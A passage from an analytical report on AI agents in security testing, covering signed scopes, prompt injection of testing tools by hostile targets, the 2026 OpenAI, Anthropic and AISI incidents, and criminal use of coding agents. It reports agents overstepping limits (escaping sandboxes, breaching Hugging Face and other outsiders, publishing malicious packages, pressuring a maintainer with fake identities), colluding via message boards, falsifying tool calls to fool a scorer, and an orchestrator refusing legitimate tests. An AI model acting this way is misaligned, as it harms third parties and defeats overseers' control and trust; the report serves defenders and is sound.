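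|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan the booking server | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Try a known flaw on the booking server | Yes | Only after a person approves | Yes | Not yet |
| Restart the booking server | Yes, if needed | Yes | No | No |
| Scan the payments server | No | No, although its account can reach it | It would be useful | No |

The worker can verify that the orchestrator sent the request to scan the payments server, and the purpose is sensible for a tester. The request is still unauthorized, because the orchestrator can't pass on a permission that the user never gave. The account's technical access to the server doesn't authorize the scan either, and treating access as permission is the mistake behind the confused deputy problem.

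The worker should decline the scan, explain why and return anything useful it already has. The orchestrator can continue with the booking server and ask the user about the payments server. The user may be able to extend the test to that server if the company owns it, but if a payment provider owns it, the provider has to agree as well.

This works only if the worker, or the code around it, knows the scope. A worker that receives just an address and the word "scan" can't find the overlap. The scope also has to be precise. "Test the booking system" could easily include the payments server, and a web address can point to several machines with different owners. A legitimate test of the booking server may also cause it to contact the payments server automatically. Someone has to settle such cases beforehand, because the rule can't clarify a vague permission.

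### Signed scopes, least privilege and human confirmation

The user signs a scope, a short record that lists the permitted machines, the permitted actions and an expiry date. The orchestrator attaches it to each subtask and may add limits but not remove any. Before a tool runs, the code around the worker checks the signature, the target address and the expiry date. This check would block the scan of the payments server even if the orchestrator had requested it and the worker had tried to run it.

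The main drawback is that the user has to describe the job in advance, although a penetration test is valuable partly because it finds things nobody expected. Each extension of the scope requires a new signature, and someone has to manage the keys and cancel scopes that are no longer valid. The signature also can't show that the user had the right to authorise the test.

A signature that proves a worker's identity doesn't show that its advice is safe. Mao and colleagues tried proving to one orchestrator model, Minimax-M3, that its workers' identities were genuine. The average harm score rose from 17.6 to 24.1 under the OpenCode harness and from 20.6 to 23.4 under Pi, but hardly changed under OpenClaw. They suggest that proof makes a familiar name more convincing. Hiding the names improved 20 of 24 measurements, but two of the four that got worse were the harm scores under OpenCode and Pi.

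Least privilege means giving each worker only the tools and access its subtask needs. Lupinacci and colleagues tested this with three models by replacing the general command line with a tool that only checks whether a machine responds. The peer agent's attack then failed, because the second agent took the address from the message and ignored the rest. Malicious instructions from a user or a document still worked, because in those cases the agents passed the whole text to a tool that didn't check it. When they used a tool with an option for running other programs, the peer attack worked again on all three models, so a tool's name doesn't reliably show how much privilege it grants.

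Narrow tools take time to build and make workers less flexible. A tester who finds an unusual service may need a program that nobody included. In the two-server example, the scanner should accept only the booking server's address, so adding a target means changing both the tool and the scope.

A person can judge cases that code can't, but needs to see what is at stake. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, warn that an approval screen may show what the first agent intends but hide that a second will make a payment and a third will edit a financial database. They also warn of approval fatigue. If five agents each ask the user to confirm their part of one operation, the user may soon approve every request without reading it. Both warnings come from a list of threats that the researchers compiled with the help of AI, and the list doesn't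 measure how often either problem occurs.

Automated checks also take time. With Minimax-M3 under OpenCode, requiring a check before any change more than doubled the average time per task, from 153 to 341 seconds. The orchestrator overlooked risks less often, but the harm score fell only from 17.6 to 17.3. Under OpenClaw, the check made six of eight measurements worse. Orchestrators there often didn't receive the safer workers' answers, so the check had less evidence to work with.

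Every safeguard of this kind will sometimes stop legitimate work, and this is more likely to happen in a long job. If each handover has a 2% chance of a mistaken refusal, independent of the others, a job with 40 handovers has about a 55% chance of at least one (1 − 0.98^40). Users who often see mistaken refusals are likely to grant wider scopes or switch the checks off. A refusal does less damage if it stops only the disputed step and gives a reason the orchestrator can act on.

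For the two servers, that means blocking the second scan in code, continuing with the first server and sending the user one request that names the payments server, its owner and the reason for the scan. If nobody answers in time, the system should refuse the scan. Nguyen and colleagues point out that some approval systems instead allow an action when the time runs out, so an attacker can submit a request on a Friday evening and wait.

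## Keeping a test within its authorised limits

The user who authorised a test of only the booking server needs that limit to hold even when the model makes a bad decision. A hostile target can cause such a decision by feeding the testing agents misleading output. The agents can also leave the authorised systems without being misled, as happened in several tests in 2026.

### When the target attacks the tester

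A worker agent in a penetration test reads whatever the target returns, including web pages, files and error messages. An attacker who controls the target writes part of what the worker reads. Most workers can run any command, so a deceived worker can do a lot of damage.

In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) examined twelve popular open-source testing tools, including PentestGPT, with seven language models. Their attacker controlled only the target and knew nothing about the tester beforehand. The researchers favoured the tools by switching on the optional sandboxes and guardrails, replacing default passwords, and assuming that the tester wiped each worker after every job.

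In all twelve tools studied, content on the target misled the agents into running the attacker's code. In ten of them, that code could then reach the operator's own machine. Three of the ten have no sandbox, so running the code was enough. The other seven run commands in containers, which the code could escape. The researchers found no reliable escape from the containers of the remaining two tools, Artemis and STRIX, which doesn't prove that none exists.

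After the first step, ordinary engineering faults caused much of the damage. Containers shared folders or networks with the program that controlled them, or had more privileges than their tools needed. The attacker could obtain secrets, such as the keys for a paid model service, in eleven of the twelve tools, and could direct all twelve at targets the operator had never chosen. Pasquini and colleagues blame this redirection on poorly enforced guardrails, although they list guardrails in only seven of the tools.

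All four researchers work for Cracken, which sells a security-testing platform and so has some interest in finding faults in free alternatives. The study also counts possible attacks rather than attacks on real testers, so it doesn't show how often testers are attacked this way.

Pasquini and colleagues assume that the model may do anything, including deliberate harm, so they limit what it can reach rather than depend on making it harder to fool. The worker is disposable and holds nothing worth stealing. The orchestration code runs on a separate network, shares no folders with the worker, and treats everything the worker returns as potentially hostile. One channel carries commands and their results, and another carries files, which a person or a program can inspect first.

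All the worker's traffic passes through a proxy, a relay outside the worker that connects only to addresses on an approved list. The model can suggest changes to the list, but only the user can make or approve them. A tool that needs extra privileges, such as a port scanner, runs in its own container, where the model can choose a few settings but can't run commands.

An attacker who takes over the worker can still misuse any connection the proxy allows. An agent that keeps a memory between jobs may also carry false notes into the next one. Pasquini and colleagues know of no reliable automatic check for false notes and suggest sharing as little memory as possible. That could weaken a system that relies on its memory as much as Co-RedTeam does, but a tester might keep some of the benefit by supplying read-only notes that a person has checked.

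### Three tests that reached outsiders

The same limits would contain a model that goes wrong without an attacker. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents had acted on outsiders' systems during tests of hacking ability. All three had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
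|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Blocked, until agents got through | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Outsiders affected | Hugging Face and customers of two other services | Three organisations | GitHub users, including open-source maintainers |
| When it happened | 10–13 July for the main attack | From April | 25–28 July |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic, in a review begun on 23 July | AISI's security team, on 28 July |

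### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given flaw in a program and retrieve hidden data as proof. Each agent had its own sandbox without internet access. The agents could install software through Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, and many used the same login.

Problems with that store began long before the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in training runs began leaving each other notes there in May, after one needed a file it couldn't reach and asked whether any other agent had it. Later that month, agents used the store to get online, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about ExploitGym agents. Staff traced the activity to the store and the improvised message board, but the on-call responders advised that the run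 didn't need to stop.

The agents used the store so heavily that it stopped working on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. The company took the store offline, removed the shared login from new jobs and blocked the flaws it had found. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand how significant the message board was. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to exchange messages and get online.

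Over the following days, they collected Hugging Face login details that people had exposed on the internet. They used these and flaws in Hugging Face's software to run commands on 41 of the server processes that handle its datasets, obtain production credentials and download four private code repositories. They went from running code in one process to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They also used an account and a program belonging to customers of two other services to store files and relay traffic. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

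Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Four days later, OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents and stopped the evaluation. It blocked the research sandboxes from accessing outside networks and removed the package store from them. It also disabled 311 areas the agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts they had created. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the main model involved, an internal research model. OpenAI's longer-term plan includes regular automated security testing, monitoring of the models' reasoning and a central process for responding to incidents.

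### Did the agents persuade each other?

OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the six days they spent at the company for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the main message board, where roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had already been active on the board for at least four hours.

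The messages gave agents the means to attack. An agent posted working login details on 10 July and found a flaw the next morning. After another agent reproduced the flaw and posted the result, hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. Agents on the board also divided the work. While the leading coordinator was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it.

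The coordinator appointed "recruiters", which looked for agents with little budget left and pressured them into experiments likely to ruin the agents' own tasks. One recruiter messaged an agent to argue that it had no score left to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others.

It is harder to tell whether messages changed what agents were willing to do. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they joined because they expected it to help the board's research and were generally inclined to help their peers. This looks like social influence, but many had started looking for ways to cheat before they found the board, usually because OpenAI had unintentionally given them an impossible task.

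The agents were also very similar. They ran on two OpenAI models, and OpenAI had trained the main one to be persistent and to collaborate. Some of that training took place while agents were already using the earlier message board. Many of the agents might have made the same choice alone if each had found the same login details. The 90% figure also lacks a comparison group, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and the analysis covers only those that used the board.

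A better test would restart saved agents from just before they read about the attack and remove the relevant messages for half of them. Wijk and colleagues couldn't do this because they had no way to run the main model. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and didn't take part, so the messages didn't persuade every agent that read them.

The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that, apart from what they note in the text, it redacted nothing important to their conclusions.

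### Anthropic's six runs

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs, six of which had led to unauthorised access to real systems. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which had supplied the test environment, had left the connection open. The prompt also set no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden data.

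The three models involved behaved differently:

- Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company, taking credentials and reaching a database with several hundred rows of production data. It eventually recognised each time that the system was real, but never stopped for that reason.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure.
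- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it had worked out that the target was real.

Mythos 5 had noted early on that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real. It then dismissed this concern, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged.

Anthropic sees a pattern consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautions that this was not a controlled comparison. The example of better behaviour comes from a single run, and even in that run the model stopped only after breaking in. Anthropic also considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The open connection supports that view, but Opus 4.7's decision to continue fits it less well.

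Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A tester who made a few hundred runs would probably never see such a case, but Anthropic made enough runs that the damage reached three organisations. The two that Anthropic had managed to contact by the time of its report had not noticed anything.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the first day of the review. It has promised to widen its continuous monitoring of transcripts and to check the companies that supply its tests more strictly. A machine-written summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also mentions a temporary halt in training.

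### AISI's ten runs

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, apparently in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in 1 of its 35. The number of runs better measures how often agents overstepped, because most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort.

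That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. It also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents followed those instructions, so agents in separate runs could influence each other through a public website.

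AISI found no real-world harm, but in several cases only a person's vigilance prevented it. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended limits. That can't be the whole explanation, because agents also exceeded those limits in runs where they had what they needed. Nobody had told them not to deceive people, and AISI had not previously thought that models with alignment training clearly needed such an instruction.

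The institute ended every run within about an hour of the alert, three days after the behaviour began. It is now adding finer network controls, and monitoring that can block an action during a run. It will also check that each task can be solved by the intended route.

### Later cases and advice

In October, India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, warned that AI developers had reported test agents entering live systems at Indian organisations and reading confidential records. None of the victims had noticed. The agency named neither the developers nor the victims (Geo News, *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, says govt*, 2026), so some of these cases may overlap with those already known. In November, Carlson (2026) reported in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* that agents in training or evaluation had accessed Australia's Medicare statistics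 service and altered a third party's database.

CERT-In advises developers to block all outbound connections that a task doesn't strictly need, and to enforce this in the network rather than by instructing the model. Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems* reports that the agency also recommends synthetic targets and test credentials. These recommendations are not a licensing rule for tests.

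Anthropic thinks a prompt that clearly stated the scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Such a prompt may be enough for a model that misunderstands its situation, but it wouldn't be enough for agents like OpenAI's, which knew the attack was out of scope and joined it anyway.

### Controls outside the model

A list of approved addresses helps, but each approved service may give an agent a route to others. OpenAI's sandboxes could reach little except the package store, but the store could reach the internet. AISI's agents needed to download tools, and the same connection let them publish code and write to strangers. A proxy should therefore distinguish between downloading and posting, and a tester should check what each approved service can fetch or store on an agent's behalf.

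The strictest option is an air gap, where the test runs on machines with no physical connection to outside systems. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) quotes an Accenture security executive who says an air gap "isn't optional anymore". An air gap suits a benchmark, since the tester can copy the necessary software in beforehand. It can't work for a test of a live booking server, because the agents have to reach a real network. Such a test has to rely on a narrow connection to one address.

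Agents also need isolation from one another. If each worker has its own login, an operator can trace an action to one worker and cut that worker off without stopping the rest. The login should stop working when the run ends. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator access.

The agents should not have access to the logs. At least 96 of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified tool calls, in which the recorded command was not the one that ran. All the examples they saw were small tests, and they were meant to fool the benchmark's automated scorer rather than people. Still, an investigator would want a second record to compare with the transcript, such as the proxy's list of connections. Someone or something also has to read the logs during the run.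 Anthropic had transcripts of its earliest incidents in April but didn't discover the incidents until July.

An operator needs the power to stop a run and a rule for when to use it. OpenAI's responders could have stopped the June run but decided against it. One simple rule is to halt any run that contacts an address outside the scope and investigate afterwards. Even if that rule wrongly stopped one run in a thousand, Anthropic would have had to repeat only about 141 of its 141,006 runs.

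False alarms do more harm in a live test, because halting a worker halfway through a change to the booking server could leave the server broken or a temporary account open. Stopping the agents also doesn't undo what they have already sent out, such as a published package or a copied password. The operator therefore needs a list of everything the workers have changed or created, a way to revoke the workers' access, and the phone number of someone at the company who can restore the server.

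## The same loop in attackers' hands, and who gets access to it

An attacker can run the same loop without an agreed scope or a contact to notify if a server breaks. Four cases published between November 2025 and October 2026 show agents operating outside an agreed test. The evidence ranges from recovered logs to a company's own blog post.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for a hacking group that it believes works for the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. CyberScoop's *China’s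 ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* wrongly describes the report as claiming at least 30 breaches, when 30 was the approximate number of targets.

The setup resembled a penetration test with worker agents. Claude split each attack into tasks such as scanning a network or checking passwords, and other instances of Claude carried them out, mostly with open-source testing tools. The attackers' program tracked progress, moved the work from one phase to the next and combined the results. People chose the targets and later decided whether to go from examining a system to breaking in, whether to use stolen credentials to reach more machines, and which data to take.

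Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of the requests. It doesn't define a unit of work, but it gives times for two examples. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for 5 to 20 minutes. People therefore accounted for about 1% to 14% of the working time in these examples.

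Neither calculation includes building the attackers' program. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that this was the hardest part and took a lot of human effort. The figures also count work that produced nothing useful. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, such as by reporting credentials that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its claims. Klein doesn't call the operation fully automatic, but he estimates that it would have needed about ten people without Claude.

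Outsiders can't check most of this account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the traces that help defenders recognise the same intruder elsewhere. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately with technology firms and research labs. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but asked which tasks AI had speeded up compared with standard tools. Without that comparison, the 80% to 90% figure doesn't show how much the attackers gained from Claude, because a conventional scanner also does nearly all of the scanning by itself.

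Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American model when it could build a private one. She suggested that the hackers wanted to be seen. That is speculation, and Anthropic hasn't published all of its evidence for attributing the attack to China.

### An agent that sent its instructions to a decoy

In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec captured an attack agent's instructions with a honeypot, a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI model. The agent searches the internet for models that their owners have left open and uses them to plan attacks at the owners' expense. Its operators mistook the decoy for a real model and sent it their entire working prompt, as Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports. The prompt came with about 74 tools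 and allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The model's instructions were to find new targets, steal databases and credentials, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency.

The honeypot did not run the tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). Symantec therefore knows from the capture what the operators wanted the agent to do, but not whether a real model would have managed it. The figure of 100,000 steps is only the number the agent was allowed to take.

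TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* notes that Symantec gives no number of attackers or compromised victims, yet the article states that the criminals stole login details. The decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most of the requests were searches for open models, attempts with stolen keys or probes for exposed settings, so the total isn't a count of this agent's attacks.

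### A beginner and 14 companies

The evidence is much better for a case that security researchers at OALABS reported in June 2026. An intruder had put Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on someone else's server. The owner found them, downloaded the intruder's whole working directory and gave it to the researchers. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that the directory held more than 1,000 agent sessions, including the intruder's prompts and the models' reasoning, and documented breaches of at least 14 companies. According to OALABS's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, there was so much material that the researchers had Claude write a program to help sort it.

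The intruder often gave a vague instruction and left Claude to find exposed services, write the code to exploit them and collect the data. He seems to have been inexperienced, since he asked Claude to edit a résumé that contained his full name. For each successful break-in, Claude drafted a report that estimated the value of the stolen data. Nothing in the logs confirms that he made any money.

Claude recorded nine policy violations across all these sessions and Codex recorded one. Most came after the break-ins, when the intruder asked how to profit from the data. Ten in 1,000 isn't a refusal rate, because some of his requests, such as the one about the résumé, were harmless.

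In this case a person did the orchestrator's job, so it shows what a coding agent can do for a beginner but is weak evidence about one model driving another. The instructions Symantec captured also seem to describe a single model with many tools. GTG-1002 used a model to direct other agents, so the closest match to the email test is a case from a security firm.

### Twenty-eight rounds with a voice assistant

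Codewall, a start-up that sells automated security testing, ran its agent against Jack & Jill, a London recruitment service with AI voice assistants. Codewall says in *AI vs AI*, published in March 2026, that the agent combined four software flaws to gain administrator rights over a company's account. The firm demonstrated this on its own account with the service and says the same method would have worked on any other customer's.

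The agent also questioned the assistant that coaches job candidates, which Codewall says nobody had told it to do. It generated speech, recorded the spoken answers and changed its approach over 28 rounds, moving from ordinary questions to attempts to extract the assistant's private instructions. The assistant revealed none of them. It did say it was a great fan when the agent posed as a journalist, and it addressed the agent as "Mr. President" when the agent posed as Donald Trump.

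Twenty-eight failures are weak evidence that the assistant is secure. Even if every round had been a serious attempt with an independent 10% chance of success, all 28 would fail about 5% of the time. Only the last rounds were jailbreak attempts, so the test included fewer than 28 real attempts.

The Decoder's *Codewall's AI agent hacked an AI recruiter, then impersonated Trump* notes that all the details come from Codewall and nobody had independently verified them. The firm's account is also a little hard to follow, because it says the agent achieved the takeover within an hour and then moved on to the voice assistant, but its timeline lists the voice tests as documented by 1 March and the takeover as confirmed on 5 March.

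A few days earlier, Codewall had reported breaking into an internal AI platform at the consultancy McKinsey. McKinsey confirmed the flaw but said a forensic investigation found no unauthorised access to client data. The security analyst Edward Kiledjian thought the attack was plausible but that Codewall's description overstated it.

### What makes the loop a test

The operators of GTG-1002 told Claude that they worked for security firms, and the intruder in the 14-company case often said that he was doing authorised work. Such claims don't prove that the work was authorised. Telling a test from an attack requires evidence from outside the conversation about whether the owner agreed, what limits the tester kept to, who received the findings and what they did with them.

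| Case | Did the owner agree? | Limits on the work | Who received the findings | Use of the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The email test | Yes | One assistant, one dummy file, one mailbox | The owner | Repair |
| Codewall and Jack & Jill | Codewall mentions no permission | Its own company account, but also a live voice service | The owner, then the public | Repair and publicity |
| GTG-1002 | No | Whatever the attackers chose | The attackers | Espionage |
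| The 14 companies | No | None apparent | The intruder | Data theft and plans to profit from it |

Codewall is the hard case. It demonstrated the takeover using its own account, told Jack & Jill's chief executive and published only after the company had repaired the flaws, which took less than an hour. But its agent started on 28 February and had documented several flaws by the next day, and the company didn't hear about them until 5 March. An owner who is told afterwards can repair the flaws but has had no chance to refuse the test, choose a convenient time or keep the agent away from a live service. If the agent really approached the voice assistant on its own initiative, nobody at either company had approved that part.

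A tester who has permission can also misuse the result. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, studied AI chat logs that hackers had left exposed. Among the skilled users, it found people collecting previously unknown software flaws to report or sell, depending on their intentions. The search for a flaw can be identical in both cases, so a model helping with it can't predict from the work alone whether the flaw will be reported or sold.

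### Open tools and printed outputs

Dreadnode ran into this problem as a tester. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who led the work on its red-teaming agent, told Help Net Security that the orchestrating model sometimes refused to build legitimate tests because it judged the tester's goal harmful. The best-protected models refuse most on subjects such as self-harm and weapons of mass destruction, where a developer has good reason to want thorough tests. To avoid such refusals, Dreadnode used a Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI for its Llama Scout tests. The refusals changed which model did the work but didn't prevent it, and an attacker could have made the same switch.

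Dheekonda argues that the attack methods are already public, so organisations run a larger risk if they don't test their systems before attackers do. Dreadnode has released its framework for others to install. The case for releasing it is strong if otherwise only attackers and a few large companies could afford to test at scale.

But putting known methods together takes more work than the argument implies. GTG-1002 used ordinary tools, and Klein said that the program connecting them took the most effort. A published framework saves its users that kind of effort, as Dheekonda partly concedes when he says that work that used to require scripting skills has become easier. Dreadnode's framework attacks AI models and wouldn't run an intrusion into a company's network, but other open tools do.

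Attackers already use some published testing tools. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) describes three operators whom the security firm Zenity Labs observed taking over exposed AI servers between March and May. One loaded Strix, an open-source penetration-testing agent, and pointed it at a working French auction site. Another loaded HexStrike-AI, which Gerard and colleagues had tested on competition puzzles. This is good evidence that published testing tools reach attackers, but it doesn't show how much harm the tools added, since the operators might have found or written something else. A fair assessment of the tools would also count the flaws that defenders found with them.

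Dreadnode's decision to print harmful outputs is harder to defend than its decision to release the tool. The paper reproduces replies from Llama Scout word for word, including malicious code and instructions for making dangerous chemicals. Dheekonda and colleagues say they did this to make the research reproducible and to help safety researchers. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that he hadn't coordinated with Meta before publication and hadn't checked whether later versions of the model resist the same attacks.

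Notifying a developer normally gives it time to repair a flaw before attackers learn about it. Notifying Meta would have achieved less because Llama Scout is an open model, and Meta can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. Meta could still have warned companies that use the model or worked on later versions. Reproducibility is also a weak reason for publishing the full replies. Another laboratory needs the goals, settings and code to repeat the experiment, and Dreadnode could have shared the replies on request with researchers who wanted to check the grading. Leaving them out of the paper would not have changed the success rates or made the tool less useful to defenders.

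### Checking who the tester is

In a verified-access programme, such as OpenAI's Daybreak for cybersecurity, the developer checks a tester's identity and then lets the model help with work it would refuse for everyone else. This addresses a real weakness, because Talos found that most of the hackers in its logs needed no sophisticated tricks and often only had to say they were allowed to do something. Nick Biasini of Talos says in IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* that he finds it hard to see how a model can support legitimate testers and keep criminals out of the same work. An identity check at least moves that decision from the model to people who can ask for documents.

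The programme would probably have spared Dreadnode some of the refusals it ran into. But it verifies only the person, so an approved tester can still point an agent at a server whose owner doesn't know about the test. To prevent that, the programme would also need something like a signed scope for each job.

Attackers can also steal approved access. The intruder in the 14-company case used a copy of Claude Code that had belonged to a software developer, and he kept archives of other stolen copies. Infobae reports that Pillar Security found an underground market reselling stolen access to more than 30 model providers at low prices. An account with fewer refusals would be worth more to such a seller. A model provider can make theft harder by tying the account to a hardware key and by checking the user's identity again when the pattern of use changes.

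Someone who fails the identity check, or doesn't want to take it, can run an open-weight model. Talos saw one attacker abandon a model that refused and switch to an uncensored version, which did the task. The OALABS researchers oppose broader refusals because they expect them to hurt defenders more than attackers, who can turn to older or less restrictive models.

Yet many attackers still use closed models. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers in the Talos study relied mostly on them, which suggests they found these models useful enough to put up with refusals and risk a ban. The logs can't show what share of all attackers use closed models, because they came from machines that ran Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Someone who used only a private open-weight model would be much less likely to appear in them.

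The value of restricting access to a model depends on how much less an attacker achieves after switching to another one. An expert may lose little, if Provos is right that a good workflow can find new flaws with an openly available model. A beginner probably loses more. In the Talos logs, novices produced tools that technically worked but were limited and hard for them to improve, and the intruder who breached 14 companies depended on Claude for most of the skill. Restricted access should therefore hinder people like him most, and a state group that can build its own system least. A direct test would give beginners the same practice network and either a restricted or an open-weight model, then compare how far they got.

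### Watching the accounts

A developer can also monitor for attacks after granting access. GTG-1002 is the best evidence that this works. Anthropic noticed the activity, spent ten days mapping it, banned accounts as it identified them and told the organisations affected. The case is also evidence that monitoring catches attacks late, since several intrusions had already succeeded. Anthropic can monitor only its own models, so a banned group can move to another provider and continue.

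Monitors can't rely on signs of skill to pick out the most dangerous users. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) classified a year of attacks involving AI using a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. They question the usual assumption that an attacker's technical sophistication or range of techniques indicates the risk. The 14-company case fits this well, since the prompts were crude and the model supplied the technique.

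Legitimate testing looks much like an attack, so false alarms are likely. Verified access could reduce them. Suppose 10,000 accounts are doing work that looks like hacking, and 100 of them (1%) belong to attackers. If 9,000 honest testers verify their identity and the developer reviews them separately, 1,000 accounts remain, and 10% of those belong to attackers. Investigators would then review about 9 honest users for each attacker they found, instead of 99. The gain disappears if attackers can get into the verified group, so the developer still needs to do some monitoring of that group.

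No provider watches the accounts when an attacker runs a model privately or takes over someone else's. Infobae reports that SentinelLabs and the internet-mapping company Censys found 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models. About half could take actions through tools as well as generate text. Ollama doesn't require a password by default. Requiring one would remove many of the free models that Symantec's agent looks for, and would inconvenience legitimate users very little. It wouldn't stop an attacker who pays for the hardware, but the payment would leave a bill and perhaps a customer record.

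### Protection for honest testers

Researchers who test without an invitation risk prosecution, a lawsuit or the loss of their account. In 2022, the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges for good-faith security research under the country's main computer-crime law. The policy covers work done solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, provided the researcher tries to avoid harm and uses the findings mainly to improve security. It doesn't require the owner's permission, so it can protect researchers who test uninvited.

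The policy doesn't stop the owner from suing, and it doesn't bind prosecutors elsewhere. This matters because the loop can reach servers in any country. A tester who probed a London company's servers, for example, would have to check what British law allows.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. The promise would matter most for closed models, where a ban ends the research, since people who test a downloaded model on their own computer have no account to lose. It would cover only the developer's own systems. OpenAI, for example, could agree to tests of its models but couldn't give anyone permission to send an agent into Hugging Face's systems.

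Criminals already call themselves researchers, and they could do so to claim legal protection. Attaching conditions to that protection gives investigators something to check, such as when the tester contacted the owner, which systems the agent touched and where the data went. An honest tester can keep those records from the start. Codewall could have begun them on 27 February with a short email asking Jack & Jill whether it wanted the test.
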